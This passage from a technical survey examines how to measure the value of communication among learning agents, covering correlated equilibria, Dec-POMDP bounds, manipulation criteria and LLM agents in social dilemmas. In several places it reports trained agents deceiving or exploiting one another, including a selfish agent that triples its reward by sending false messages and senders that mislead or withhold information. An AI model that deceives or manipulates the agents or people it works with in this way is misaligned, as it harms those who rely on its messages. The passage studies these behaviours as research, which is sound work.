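A narrow channel can also make a score of 1 impossible. Suppose the hidden version had four doors and agent 1 could send only one bit. The best code would split the doors into two pairs, and agent 2 would be right half the time, for a total of 3. Since $I$ is 1.5 and $M$ is 6, that code would score only 0.33. Replacing $M$ with the best total that the channel permits would make the score measure the agents and not the channel.

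### What self-interest allows

When every agent knows everything relevant, $I$ equals $M$ and information can't raise either. Talk might still matter by changing which outcomes self-interested agents can sustain. The standard example comes from Robert Aumann, who introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, use this version of his game:

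| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: top** | 5, 1 (total 6) | 0, 0 (total 0) |
| **Agent 1: bottom** | 4, 4 (total 8) | 1, 5 (total 6) |

The highest total, 8, is at bottom-left, but neither agent would stay there, since each could get 5 by switching. The game has two equilibria in which each agent plays a single action, top-left and bottom-right, both with a total of 6. In a third, each agent flips a coin, and the expected total is 5. The highest total at any Nash equilibrium is therefore 6.

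A mediator now picks top-left, bottom-left or bottom-right with equal probability and privately tells each agent only its own part. If agent 1 is told "top", agent 2 is going left, so agent 1 gets 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. If agent 1 is told "bottom", agent 2 is equally likely to go left or right, so agent 1 expects 2.5 either way and has no reason to disobey. The same reasoning applies to agent 2. This is a correlated equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. The expected total is $(6 + 8 + 6)/3 = 6\tfrac{2}{3}$.

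A mediator that can only make recommendations cannot do better. Agent 1 will obey "bottom" only if bottom-right is at least as likely as bottom-left. Agent 2 will obey "left" only if top-left is at least as likely as bottom-left. So bottom-left, the cell worth 8, can come up at most one time in three, and no other cell is worth more than 6.

Ashlagi and colleagues turn these totals into two ratios:

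- The mediation value is the best correlated total divided by the best Nash total, here $10/9$. It measures what a trusted adviser adds.
- The enforcement value is the maximum total divided by the best correlated total, here $6/5$. It measures what the power to dictate would add beyond advice.

The product of the mediation value and the enforcement value is $8/6$, the ratio of the maximum total to the best Nash total. For games with two agents, two actions each and no negative payoffs, Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value never exceeds $4/3$. It has no upper limit if one agent has a third action or if there is a third agent. The enforcement value has no upper limit even in games with two agents and two actions each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between Susan and Roberto, slacking is better for each agent whatever the other does, so advice changes nothing and the mediation value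 is 1. The enforcement value is $14/12$.

*On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) reports the standard result that cheap talk between two rational players gives them only averages of Nash payoffs. The mediation value is therefore not the value of communication for two agents who simply talk to each other.

Both agents have heard everything by the time the conversation ends, so neither has a private recommendation to act on, and whatever they do next must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In Aumann's game, the best total payoff with open talk is therefore still 6, but the agents can use talk to divide it more evenly. If each announces a random bit at the same moment, they can play top-left when the bits match and bottom-right when they differ, which gives each an expected payoff of 3. This argument assumes that both agents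 understand every message. If one of them can't read some of what the other sends, they may end the conversation knowing different things.

In the game of Chicken, the bound on total welfare depends on how the agents communicate and whether they play an equilibrium. If both drivers swerve, each earns 6. If only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7, and if neither does, both get nothing. The highest total in a Nash equilibrium is 9.33, a mediator can raise it to 10.5, and the maximum is 12. Garrido-Merchán treats 10.5 as a bound on what any learned protocol can achieve in this game, but for two self-interested agents talking openly, the bound is 9.33. Learning agents often don't play an equilibrium, and then the only bound is 12.

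Cryptography offers a partial way around the limit. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) describes a result by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin that two agents with limited computing power can replace the mediator by exchanging encrypted messages, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Their proof allows empty threats, meaning threats that an agent would not want to carry out. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

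Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024) prove in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* that when four players all know the payoffs, they can reach essentially every correlated equilibrium through cheap talk alone. An experiment with two agents may therefore understate what self-interested agents can gain by talking in larger groups.

Repeating the game also changes the equilibrium ceiling, even if the players send no messages. Suppose Susan and Roberto play their game over and over with no known last round, and each works hard until the other slacks, then slacks forever. A player who slacks gains a point in that round but loses a point in every later one, so neither benefits from slacking if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Both then keep working hard, and their total is 14 in every round, the most the game allows.

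Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, use the equilibrium with the highest welfare as the target for learning and measure how far agents fall short of it. Their agents don't know the payoff table and see only their own rewards. After trying out an action for a while, each agent sends one bit. It sends "discontent" if another action would have given it a noticeably higher reward. Otherwise it sends "content" with a probability that rises with its own reward. Kiremitci and Sayin set these probabilities so that the chance of everyone sending "content" depends only on the agents' total reward. The agents eventually settle on the actions that most often led all of them to send "content".

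Here a channel is useful even in games where $I$ equals $M$, because the agents start without knowing which joint action is best. The definition of $I$ omits this difficulty because it assumes the agents can agree on good policies in advance. The choice of target also matters. If no agent may gain by switching, the target for the Prisoner's Dilemma is 12, and a pair that cooperates appears to do better than optimal. Kiremitci and Sayin let the user set a tolerance for such gains. With a tolerance of one point, mutual hard work counts as an equilibrium and the target becomes 14.

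### What "independently" can mean

Much confusion about silent baselines comes from the word "independently", which researchers use for at least five different conditions. For the independent ceiling, it means only that the agents have no communication channel. They may still share a plan and aim to increase total welfare.

It can also mean that the agents don't take part in any joint project. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, placed two agents, a stag and two plants on a small grid. An agent earns 2 for reaching a plant, 25 for reaching the stag together with the other agent, and −1 for reaching it alone. A pair can earn at most 4 without a joint hunt, while a joint hunt earns 50. Yasir and colleagues therefore take a stable average above 4 as a sign that the agents sometimes hunt together.

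That is a good test for joint hunting, but a pair can total more than 4 without communicating. Both agents see the whole grid, so they can hunt together silently if they have an agreed plan. If adding a channel raised the total from 4 to 40, it would show that the agents had started hunting together, but not that they needed messages to do it.

In game theory, acting independently often means acting from self-interest, and $E_{\text{silent}}$ is the corresponding figure. The gap between $E_{\text{silent}}$ and $I$ comes from incentives. In Susan and Roberto's single round, it is the difference between 12 and 14, and no amount of shared information would remove it.

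In machine learning, "independent" usually means that agents are trained separately. The welfare such learners reach is a no-channel baseline, which can be anywhere at or below $I$. Yasir and colleagues trained their agents this way in eight versions of the stag game, and in three of them the average total rarely rose above 4. Agents can fail this way even when their interests don't conflict. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents with identical rewards each choose 0 or 1. They earn nothing if both choose 0, a large reward if both choose 1, and a penalty if they differ. A pair that has settled on 0 will stay there, however large the reward for both choosing 1, because either agent would lose by switching alone.

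Finally, it can mean that the agents run identical policies and randomize independently. Suppose two agents each earn 1 only if they choose different actions. If someone assigns them roles, together they earn 2 every time. If both must choose the first action with the same probability $p$, they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half, so their expected total is at most 1. The linearity argument doesn't apply because changing $p$ changes both agents' policies at once.

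Letting the agents send one bit each, simultaneously, raises this ceiling to 1.5. If the bits are random, they differ half the time, and the agents can then use them to assign roles and earn 2. When the bits match, the agents earn 1 on average, as they would without messages. With $k$ rounds of messages the ceiling is $2 - 2^{-k}$. The messages carry only the results of the agents' own coin flips, not information about the world, and would be unnecessary if the agents had an agreed assignment of roles.

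Two copies of one language model with similar prompts, like the silent pairs in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, may be close to this situation. An experimenter could give the agents different roles in the silent condition to check how much of the gain from talk comes from telling similar agents apart.

Some of these distinctions disappear when no agent's actions affect another agent's rewards or observations. $W$ is then a sum of separate terms, each depending on one agent's policy, so agents that pursue only their own rewards also maximise the total. All the ceilings are equal if every agent sees everything relevant, but they can differ if one agent has information that another could use. For example, if only agent 2 earned anything in the hidden version of the door game, $I$ would be 2 and $M$ would be 4, and agent 1 would have no reason to help or mislead agent 2.

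### Finding the ceilings in larger tasks

For a task with many steps and private observations, the pooled ceiling is easier to compute than the independent ceiling because it involves only one decision maker. The independent ceiling is the solution to a team problem. Every agent receives the group's total reward instead of its own, and the aim is to find the best set of policies in which each agent uses only its own observations. Planning researchers call this a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, and have studied it mainly for teams that do share a reward. Their methods also apply to mixed motives because $I$ does not depend on the agents' incentives.

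The difficulty is the number of possible policies. Fixed rules are enough, by the same one-agent-at-a-time argument as before, so a small problem can be solved by listing every combination. Each rescuer has four possible rules for turning a signal into a door, which gives 16 pairs to check. With two agents, two actions and two possible observations per step, three steps already give 16,384 joint policies, and a fourth raises that to over a billion. As Garrido-Merchán notes, the general problem is complete for the complexity class NEXP, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently.

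One exact method imagines a coordinator that sees only what all the agents know in common. Because good actions depend on private observations, the coordinator gives each agent a rule for choosing an action based on what that agent privately observes. This turns the team problem into a single-agent one, but the number of possible rules grows quickly. With three agents, eight possible private observations and four actions, Garrido-Merchán counts about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of rules for a single step. The method is practical mainly when most of what the agents see is public.

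In larger tasks, researchers have to settle for bounds. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves this order for the team problem:

$$Q^* \le Q_{\text{BG}} \le Q_{\text{POMDP}} \le Q_{\text{MDP}}$$

Each $Q$ is an expected future reward under a different assumption about what the agents know. $Q^*$ is for agents without a channel, so its value at the start of the task gives $I$. $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ gives $M$, and *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes it as the case where agents instantly broadcast their private observations. $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ assumes that the agents see the true state, even the parts that none of them could observe. $Q_{\text{BG}}$ assumes that they receive one another's observations one step late.

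To prove that information passed, an experimenter needs a total above some upper bound on $I$. The pooled value is an upper bound, but no group can exceed it, so it can't be used for this test. The $Q_{\text{BG}}$ value, which assumes that agents get the same information a step late, is more promising. It is also an upper bound on $I$, and agents with a fast channel can sometimes exceed it. In a one-step task, late information is useless, so the $Q_{\text{BG}}$ value equals $I$.

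The best score that silent agents have achieved so far is only a lower bound on $I$. The threshold of 13 that Eccles and colleagues used in Treasure Hunt is such a bound.

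## The view that every agent must gain

A total above the independent ceiling proves that information passed between the agents, but one of them may have lost from the exchange. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) argued that agents communicate only if the sender and the receiver both benefit. They classed a transfer of information as manipulation if it leaves either agent worse off than silence would.

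The argument dates from an earlier period, when most researchers trained small networks from scratch on tasks with one shared reward. The few experiments with separate rewards had found that independent learners made little use of a communication channel. Noukhovitch and colleagues set out to show that such agents could learn to use one with ordinary training. They succeeded, but also found that they could not tell from the summed rewards whether both agents were better off.

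The distinction comes from biology. According to *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, the first researchers on animal signals thought that signals benefited the species rather than the individual sender or receiver, which is close to judging a channel by group welfare. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs instead described signals as a way for senders to manipulate receivers. Some biologists now reserve the word "signal" for cases where both sides benefit. *Concentration-dependent activity of antibiotics in natural environments* applies this rule to the chemicals that bacteria release, and classifies a chemical as a cue or a form of coercion if only one side benefits.

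### Two targets on a circle

In the game that Noukhovitch and colleagues designed, the sender has a target on a circle, with every angle equally likely. The receiver's target is a fixed $b$ degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one message. The receiver sees only the message, not even its own target, and picks a point $a$ on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target $T_i$:

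$$L_i = \min\left(|T_i - a|,\; 360 - |T_i - a|\right)$$

Group welfare is minus the sum of the two losses. At $b = 0$ the agents have the same target. At $b = 180$ moving towards one target always means moving away from the other, so the losses always add up to 180 and the conflict is total. Values in between give mixed-motive games.

Without messages, each target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 180 degrees from whatever point the receiver picks. Each agent therefore expects a loss of 90, for a total of 180. No silent policy can change this, so the independent ceiling is known exactly here, and an average total loss below 180 must come from the messages.

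For $b$ below 180, the two targets divide the circle into a short arc of $b$ degrees and a longer one. Any point on the short arc cuts it into two pieces, one the sender's loss and the other the receiver's, so the total loss is $b$. Points off the short arc give a larger total, so $b$ is the minimum.

This is how it works out at $b = 120$:

| Receiver's choice | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Total |
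|---|---|---|---|
| A guess, in silence | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| The receiver's own target | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| The point halfway between the targets | 60 | 60 | 120 |

If the receiver always hits its own target, the total loss falls from 180 to 120 degrees, the lowest possible. But the sender's loss rises from 90 to 120, so it would have done better without communication. If the receiver instead chooses the point halfway between the two targets, the total loss is the same, and both agents do 30 degrees better than they would without communication.

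Both agents gain at this bias only if the receiver's point is between 30 and 90 degrees from its own target, a range that covers half of the short arc. At $b = 150$, only a fifth of the arc qualifies. If $b$ is 90 or less, the sender loses no more than it would in silence, even when the receiver hits its own target exactly.

### What the trained networks did

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks as independent learners at seven biases, from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. Such training depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate and network size, so they tried 100 random combinations of settings at each bias and averaged the results over five random seeds. Because most pairs never settled on a fixed code, the researchers averaged the losses over the last 10 of 30 training epochs.

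In the first experiment, the sender chose one symbol from a vocabulary of at most 256. The lowest total loss rose with the bias. At low biases, the pairs did clearly better than they would have without communicating, and they needed no special reward for communicating. At a bias of around 120 degrees, the transfer of information became erratic and negligible, and at 180 degrees the messages were uninformative. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's result that agents can communicate less information as their interests diverge. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reports that people in laboratory experiments also transmit less as their preferences diverge, though they often reveal more than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

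The researchers then let the sender transmit a real number instead of a symbol. Total losses were lower than with symbols, so this was the better channel by the usual measure. But at biases of 120 and 150, the receiver in the best runs came close to its own target, while the sender's loss was usually close to $b$ and well above 90. Across the 100 settings, the sender's loss tended to exceed the receiver's by about $b$, the largest difference the geometry allows. With symbols, the receiver usually did somewhat better than the sender, but only some runs at the two high biases showed manipulation.

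An appendix to the paper rules out the conclusion that numbers are exploitable and symbols are not. The exploited senders had probably learned badly. The sender's number included random noise, and its network had to learn how much. At first the network learned the variance of the noise. In a later version it learned the logarithm of the variance instead, and this small technical change removed most of the manipulation. At 120 and 150 degrees, the losses also became fairer and lower overall.

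A sender with a loss of 120 could also easily bring it back to 90 by transmitting the same number every time, which would give the receiver no information. The receiver can likewise ignore the messages and expect a loss of 90. So at any equilibrium of this game, both agents do at least as well as they would without communicating. Manipulation can occur only while at least one agent has not yet found a better policy, which is common among learning agents.

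A sender can benefit even when the receiver learns faster than it does. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a version of Crawford and Sobel's game in which the sender learns by trial and error and the receiver always responds optimally to the sender's current policy. When the sender wanted a higher action than the receiver did, no stable code existed. The sender kept exaggerating and the receiver kept correcting for it, but in simulations both earned more than in the best equilibrium of the original game.

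Both can gain because their losses are squared distances. Write $x$ for the truth, $y$ for the receiver's action and $\delta$ for the gap between the actions the two agents want. The sender's expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - x - \delta)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - x)^2\right] + \delta^2$$

The cross term vanishes because a receiver that responds optimally is right on average. The sender's loss is therefore the receiver's loss plus a constant, so anything the receiver learns helps both equally. In that game the total improves only when both agents gain, but on the circle, where losses grow in proportion to distance, it can improve without both gaining.

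### Squaring the losses

Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed to compare training runs by the sum of squared losses instead of the plain sum. The agents still train on their ordinary losses, and the squared measure only decides which of the 100 settings counts as the best. If the receiver's point is on the short arc, $u$ degrees from the halfway point, the measure is

$$\left(\tfrac{b}{2} + u\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{b}{2} - u\right)^2 = \tfrac{b^2}{2} + 2u^2$$

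The squared measure, on which lower scores are better, is smallest at $u = 0$, whereas the plain sum is $b$ for every $u$ on the arc. Of two points with the same total, the more even split therefore scores better on the squared measure. At $b = 120$, the even split scores 7,200 and full exploitation of the sender scores 14,400.

Silence scores $90^2 + 90^2$, or 16,200, so the measure still ranks full exploitation above silence, even though the sender would be better off in silence. (Squaring each round's losses before averaging gives silence an even worse score, 21,600, because some guesses are far off.) Full exploitation scores better than silence for any bias below about 127 degrees but harms the sender for any bias above 90, so the measure rewards manipulation between those two values.

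The squared score can even rank manipulation above a result that benefits both agents. Suppose that, at $b = 120$, one run ends with average losses of 100 for the sender and 20 for the receiver, and another ends with 75 for each. The first run ranks higher because its squared score is lower (10,400 against 11,250). But the sender in that run does worse than it would without communication, while both agents in the second run do better.

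The researchers call the squared measure a heuristic and say that the best run it finds may still be manipulative. They therefore add a condition that allows no trade-off between the agents. Let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s own expected reward. Then the condition is

$$R_i^{\text{channel}} > R_i^{\text{no channel}} \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

They suggest adding this condition to existing measures of communication, such as joint reward. It is stricter than a positive $\Delta W$, since the sum must rise if every agent's reward does. It also requires more of experimenters, who have to report the reward each agent earns without communication.

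### A selfish agent among cooperative ones

In the circular game, the receiver exploited the sender. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) had already shown that a sender can exploit its receivers. In one of its tasks, six agents explore a grid divided into two halves. Only cells in the right half give a reward, and each gives it only to the first agent that enters. The agents first learned to cooperate using messages. The researchers then replaced one of them with a selfish agent and trained it on its own reward while keeping the policies of the other five fixed. Finally, the other five trained further with the selfish agent present.

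| | Each cooperative agent | Selfish agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent cannot send messages | 47.5 | 27.6 | 265 |
| Selfish agent can send messages | 34.8 | 90.9 | 265 |
| The other five have trained further | 50.8 | 10.4 | 264 |

The selfish agent more than tripled its reward by sending false information about which cells it had covered. The other agents lost as much as it gained, so the total reward did not change. Such communication fails the condition that every agent must gain.

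On another task, in which sixteen agents had to reach their own destinations without blocking one another, the damage does show in the total. When the selfish agent could send messages, it gained about 20 points and each of the other fifteen lost about 19, so the total fell from about 438 to 171. How well group welfare detects manipulation therefore depends on how closely the manipulator's gain matches the others' losses.

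As in the circular game, the exploited agents could learn to avoid being exploited. After further training, the five cooperative agents did nearly as well as in the original team, and the selfish agent did worse than when it could not send messages.

### A negotiation in which one agent preferred silence

Noukhovitch and colleagues also used their condition to explain a well-known negative result from *Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). In that study, two agents divided a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private value for each item, from 0 to 10. The agents took turns proposing what they would keep, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, or accepted a proposal that asked for more than the pool held, both got nothing.

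The researchers opened or closed two channels between the agents. The proposal channel let each agent see the other's proposals, and the linguistic channel let them send each other strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk. With both closed, an agent had to decide whether to accept a proposal it could not see. The table gives the pair's joint reward as a share of the maximum.

| | Neither channel | Cheap talk | Proposals | Both |
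|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent trained on its own reward | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Both agents trained on the sum | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

In one negotiation, two self-interested agents that could see proposals had 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry to divide. The first agent valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1. The second valued them at 8, 3 and 2. After some haggling, the second agent asked for 4 peppers and 1 cherry. That division is worth 37 to the first agent and 35 to the second, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

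Cheap talk did not help self-interested agents. Their messages consisted mostly of a single symbol, and they alternated randomly in taking the whole pool. Cao and colleagues concluded that such agents could not learn to use the channel effectively, and took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge.

Without communication, the agents' total was 0.77, even though one agent took nearly everything. The total barely reflects this imbalance because an item is worth 5 on average to any given agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more, so giving the whole pool to one agent still yields roughly 73% of the maximum.

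Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment. As before, agents that could see proposals divided the pool fairly evenly, but the result for cheap talk did not replicate. In the original, the agents had alternated erratically, so each did about equally well on average. In the reproduction, cheap talk changed almost nothing, and the agent that moved first took nearly everything, as it did without communication. The original code was not public, and Noukhovitch and colleagues could not resolve the difference after several weeks of work with help from the original researchers.

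Noukhovitch and colleagues gave the agents a ready-made code to check whether they were simply failing to invent one. Each message was now the agent's actual proposal, and the agent chose which of the three quantities to show. Showing all three would have been very easy to learn. The second agent seemed to be trying to communicate, but the first hid everything, and the rewards did not change. The first agent had good reason to hide its proposals, because it took nearly everything without communication and only slightly more than half when proposals were visible. A $\Delta W$ near zero can therefore mean that an agent has learned to withhold information rather than that the pair has failed to learn.

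The researchers then changed the rules so that the game ended only when one agent's proposal matched the other's latest one. An agent could no longer accept a proposal it had not seen, which made the second agent harder to exploit. When the agents could not talk, both now did equally badly. With cheap talk, both earned more on average, although their rewards fluctuated and they still left much of the value unclaimed. The experiment shows that self-interested agents can learn cheap talk in this game, but the new rule also made silence much worse for the agent that had previously benefited most from it.

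Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that communication emerges only if both agents can benefit. This fits their experiments but does not hold for all signalling games. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, sampled a large space of these games and measured common interest in two ways, both based on how sender and receiver ranked the receiver's possible actions. They found informative equilibria even in some games with no common interest by either measure. Such games were rare, and informative equilibria became more common as common interest increased.

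The negotiation game also shows a weakness in the condition. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, making proposals visible raised the total from 0.77 to 0.87 and gave each agent more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. But the agent that had taken nearly everything without communication was now worse off, so the condition, taken literally, classes this larger and fairer outcome as manipulation. This baseline in effect gives a veto to whichever agent does best when agents can't communicate.

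### Compensation for the agent that loses

A defender of group welfare can reply that one agent's loss may be acceptable if another gains more. Under the compensation principle, a version of this idea from economics, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In the circular game at $b = 120$, full exploitation leaves the receiver 90 points better off and the sender 30 worse off. If the receiver transferred 60 points to the sender, each would have a net loss of 60, the same as with an even split. More generally, a positive $\Delta W$ means that some set of transfers would leave every agent better off, if rewards can pass between the agents one for one and a point is worth the same to each.

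Taking turns can have the same effect as payment. If the two agents swap roles every round, each has an average loss of 60, less than under silence, even though whichever agent is sending is exploited in every round. If one operator owns both agents, as in the warehouse, there may be nobody to compensate. The objection is strongest when the agents act for different people and no payment is made, but $\Delta W$ doesn't show whether there was a payment.

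In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (May 2026), Sreenivas and Larson tested what happens when learning agents can pay for information. They began with a standard example without payments. A student is strong with probability 1/3, and a professor knows whether the student is strong but a recruiter doesn't. The professor earns 1 if the recruiter hires the student. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. Without a letter from the professor, the recruiter hires nobody and both earn 0.

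Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $q$ of the weak ones, and the recruiter hires everyone with a recommendation. The professor earns $1/3 + 2q/3$ on average and the recruiter earns $1/3 - 2q/3$. Whatever $q$ is, the total is 2/3. An honest professor ($q = 0$) gives each of them 1/3. The professor's best policy is $q = 1/2$, the highest value at which hiring still doesn't lose the recruiter money on average, and it gives the professor 2/3 and the recruiter 0. (This isn't cheap talk, because the professor commits to $q$ in advance. Without that commitment, the professor would recommend everyone and the recruiter would ignore the letters.)

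The learning agents in Sreenivas and Larson's experiment came close to this, with the professor receiving 0.54 and the recruiter 0.06. Group welfare can be used to distinguish this outcome from one in which the professor communicates nothing, but not from one in which the professor is honest.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) had used the same example as one of two test tasks in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They plotted the summed rewards to support their claim that a self-interested and "somewhat deceptive" sender does not harm social welfare. In the letter game the sum could hardly have shown any harm, because every $q$ gives the same total as long as the recruiter follows the letters. Their method partly protects the receiver by pushing the sender towards messages that the receiver has reason to act on. At the professor's best policy, however, this protection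 guarantees the recruiter only 0, which is what it would have earned without letters.

Sreenivas and Larson's second task was a 10-by-10 grid with one apple and one diamond, each of which reappears elsewhere when collected. The receiver moves around and wants only apples, but it sees just the cells near it. The sender sees the whole grid and recommends moves. At an angle of 0 degrees the sender also wants only apples, at 90 it wants only diamonds, and at 180 it loses a point for every apple. In the version with payments, the sender offers its advice in return for a share of the receiver's reward, and the receiver can only accept or refuse. These are the results when the receiver sees about a tenth of the grid:

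| Angle | No payments: sender, receiver | Total | Payments: sender, receiver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7, 53.7 | 107.4 | 78.5, 6.3 | 84.8 |
| 45 | 49.5, 33.2 | 82.8 | 69.3, 5.5 | 74.8 |
| 90 | 47.7, −6.3 | 41.4 | 34.8, −3.4 | 31.4 |
| 180 | −35.4, −6.2 | −41.6 | −33.9, −8.4 | −42.3 |

Payments lowered the two agents' combined reward at all six angles tested, both here and when the receiver could see about half the grid, although some of the drops are small. A payment only moves reward from one agent to the other, so the agents must have been collecting less of value. With identical interests, for instance, the receiver collected 64 apples per episode with payments and 75 without. Refused offers may explain part of this, since a receiver that refuses gets no advice for the rest of the episode.

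The payments also did not compensate anyone for a loss. When the agents had identical interests, neither lost anything from the advice, yet the sender still took most of the receiver's reward. It could do so because it set the terms and the receiver earned only −20.8 without advice. A receiver that paid for advice ended with 6.3, so it had still gained by the test of Noukhovitch and colleagues. The test requires only that each agent do better than it would without communication, so it does not limit how unevenly they share the gain.

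When the agents' interests are directly opposed, the sender can lose by giving advice. Sreenivas and Larson don't report what the sender would earn in silence, but their other figures at 180 degrees allow an estimate. Each apple gives the receiver a point and takes one from the sender, and both agents also lose about 21 points per episode whatever they collect, so their rewards always add up to about −42. Since the receiver alone earns −20.8, the sender would earn about −21 in silence. With free advice it earned −35.4, so it lost about 14 points by advising, and the receiver gained about as much. The sender could not stay silent, as the first agent in the negotiation game did, because the set-up let it choose only how often to recommend the receiver's best move instead of its own.

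## The view that cooperation lies in how agents behave

A communication channel can make every agent better off without making any of them more cooperative, for instance if messages only help each agent see what is good for itself. Some researchers therefore judge cooperation by how an agent behaves when helping lowers its own payoff, when its partners stop helping, or when the stakes change. Total group welfare is measured with one set of partners and one set of payoffs, so readers can't tell from it how the agents would behave in other situations.

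Group welfare doesn't always show how agents behaved, even in the situation at hand. Suppose a large population plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 7 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 10 while the cooperator earns nothing. If every agent cooperates a third of the time, a pair's combined payoff averages $\tfrac19 \times 14 + \tfrac49 \times 10 = 6$. If a third of the agents always cooperate and the rest never do, the combined payoff also averages 6, but the cooperators average 2.33 each and the defectors 3.33.

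In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used these payoffs to compare language models with people who had played the same game on the same networks. On a grid of 625 players, the model closest to the human data cooperated 29% of the time, and the people 37%. Individual rates varied much less among copies of the model than among the people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points. The copies also responded differently from the people to what their neighbours had just done.

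### Four games with the same four payoffs

Lorè and colleagues used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in all four of their games and changed only which outcome earns which payoff. Each agent chooses A or B. Each gets $R$ if both choose A and $P$ if both choose B. If their choices differ, the agent that chose B gets $T$ and the agent that chose A gets $S$.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Both A | One A, one B | Both B |
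|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | $T>R>P>S$ | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 5 (total 5) | 1, 1 (total 2) |
| Snowdrift | $T>R>S>P$ | 3, 3 (total 6) | 1, 5 (total 6) | 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Stag Hunt | $R>T>P>S$ | 5, 5 (total 10) | 0, 3 (total 3) | 1, 1 (total 2) |
| Harmony | $R>S>T>P$ | 5, 5 (total 10) | 3, 1 (total 4) | 0, 0 (total 0) |

In Harmony, A is better for each agent whatever the other does. Two entirely selfish agents therefore reach the maximum total of 10, so that total is no evidence that either would give anything up for the other. In the Stag Hunt, A is better only if the partner also chooses A, so a total of 10 requires confidence in the partner but no sacrifice. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game here in which B is always better for the individual.

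Mutual cooperation earns a higher total than one-sided exploitation only if

$$2R > T + S$$

This condition holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation totals 6 and exploitation totals 5. It fails in Snowdrift, where both total 6, so $W$ is the same whether both agents earn 3 or one earns 5 and the other 1. If $T$ were 7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitation would total 7, and a group could raise its welfare by cooperating less. Game theorists usually include the condition in the definition of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because without it two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

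Even when the condition holds, an average can be ambiguous. A pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma averages 5 per round if one agent exploits the other every time, but also if both cooperate in three rounds out of four and both defect in the fourth.

Lorè and colleagues ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game, framing (such as business or international relations) and treatment, for a total of 19,200 games. The agents did not know how many rounds they would play. These are the results per round, without messages and then with them:

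| Game | Group welfare | Rounds in which both chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4.67 → 5.48 | 42% → 72% |
| Snowdrift | 4.49 → 5.62 | 48% → 75% |
| Stag Hunt | 6.76 → 8.73 | 56% → 83% |
| Harmony | 6.79 → 8.86 | 58% → 83% |

The largest gain, about 2.07 points, came in Harmony, the game in which cooperating never requires a sacrifice. Most of it came from models that had played against their own interests without messages. In 591 of 600 Harmony games without messages between copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, both agents changed their action every round. Pairs that started on the same action alternated between totals of 10 and 0, while pairs that started on different actions stayed at 4. Messages raised Qwen's average total from 4.74 to 9.36. Gemma 2 9B had mostly played A even without messages, and its average total rose only from 9.18 to 9.31.

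In Snowdrift, every outcome except mutual B totals 6, so the whole gain in $W$ comes from mutual B falling from 25% of rounds to 6%. One-sided rounds also fell, from 27% to 18%, but that had no effect on $W$.

The researchers measured conduct by how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all conditions, messages cut this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. They significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and increased it in five, all with social or team framings. An agent that flipped a coin each round would switch at most half the time, so the models' alternation without messages was systematic. Mutual reciprocity doesn't explain the agents that alternated in step, because two agents that copy each other's last move and start with the same action never switch.

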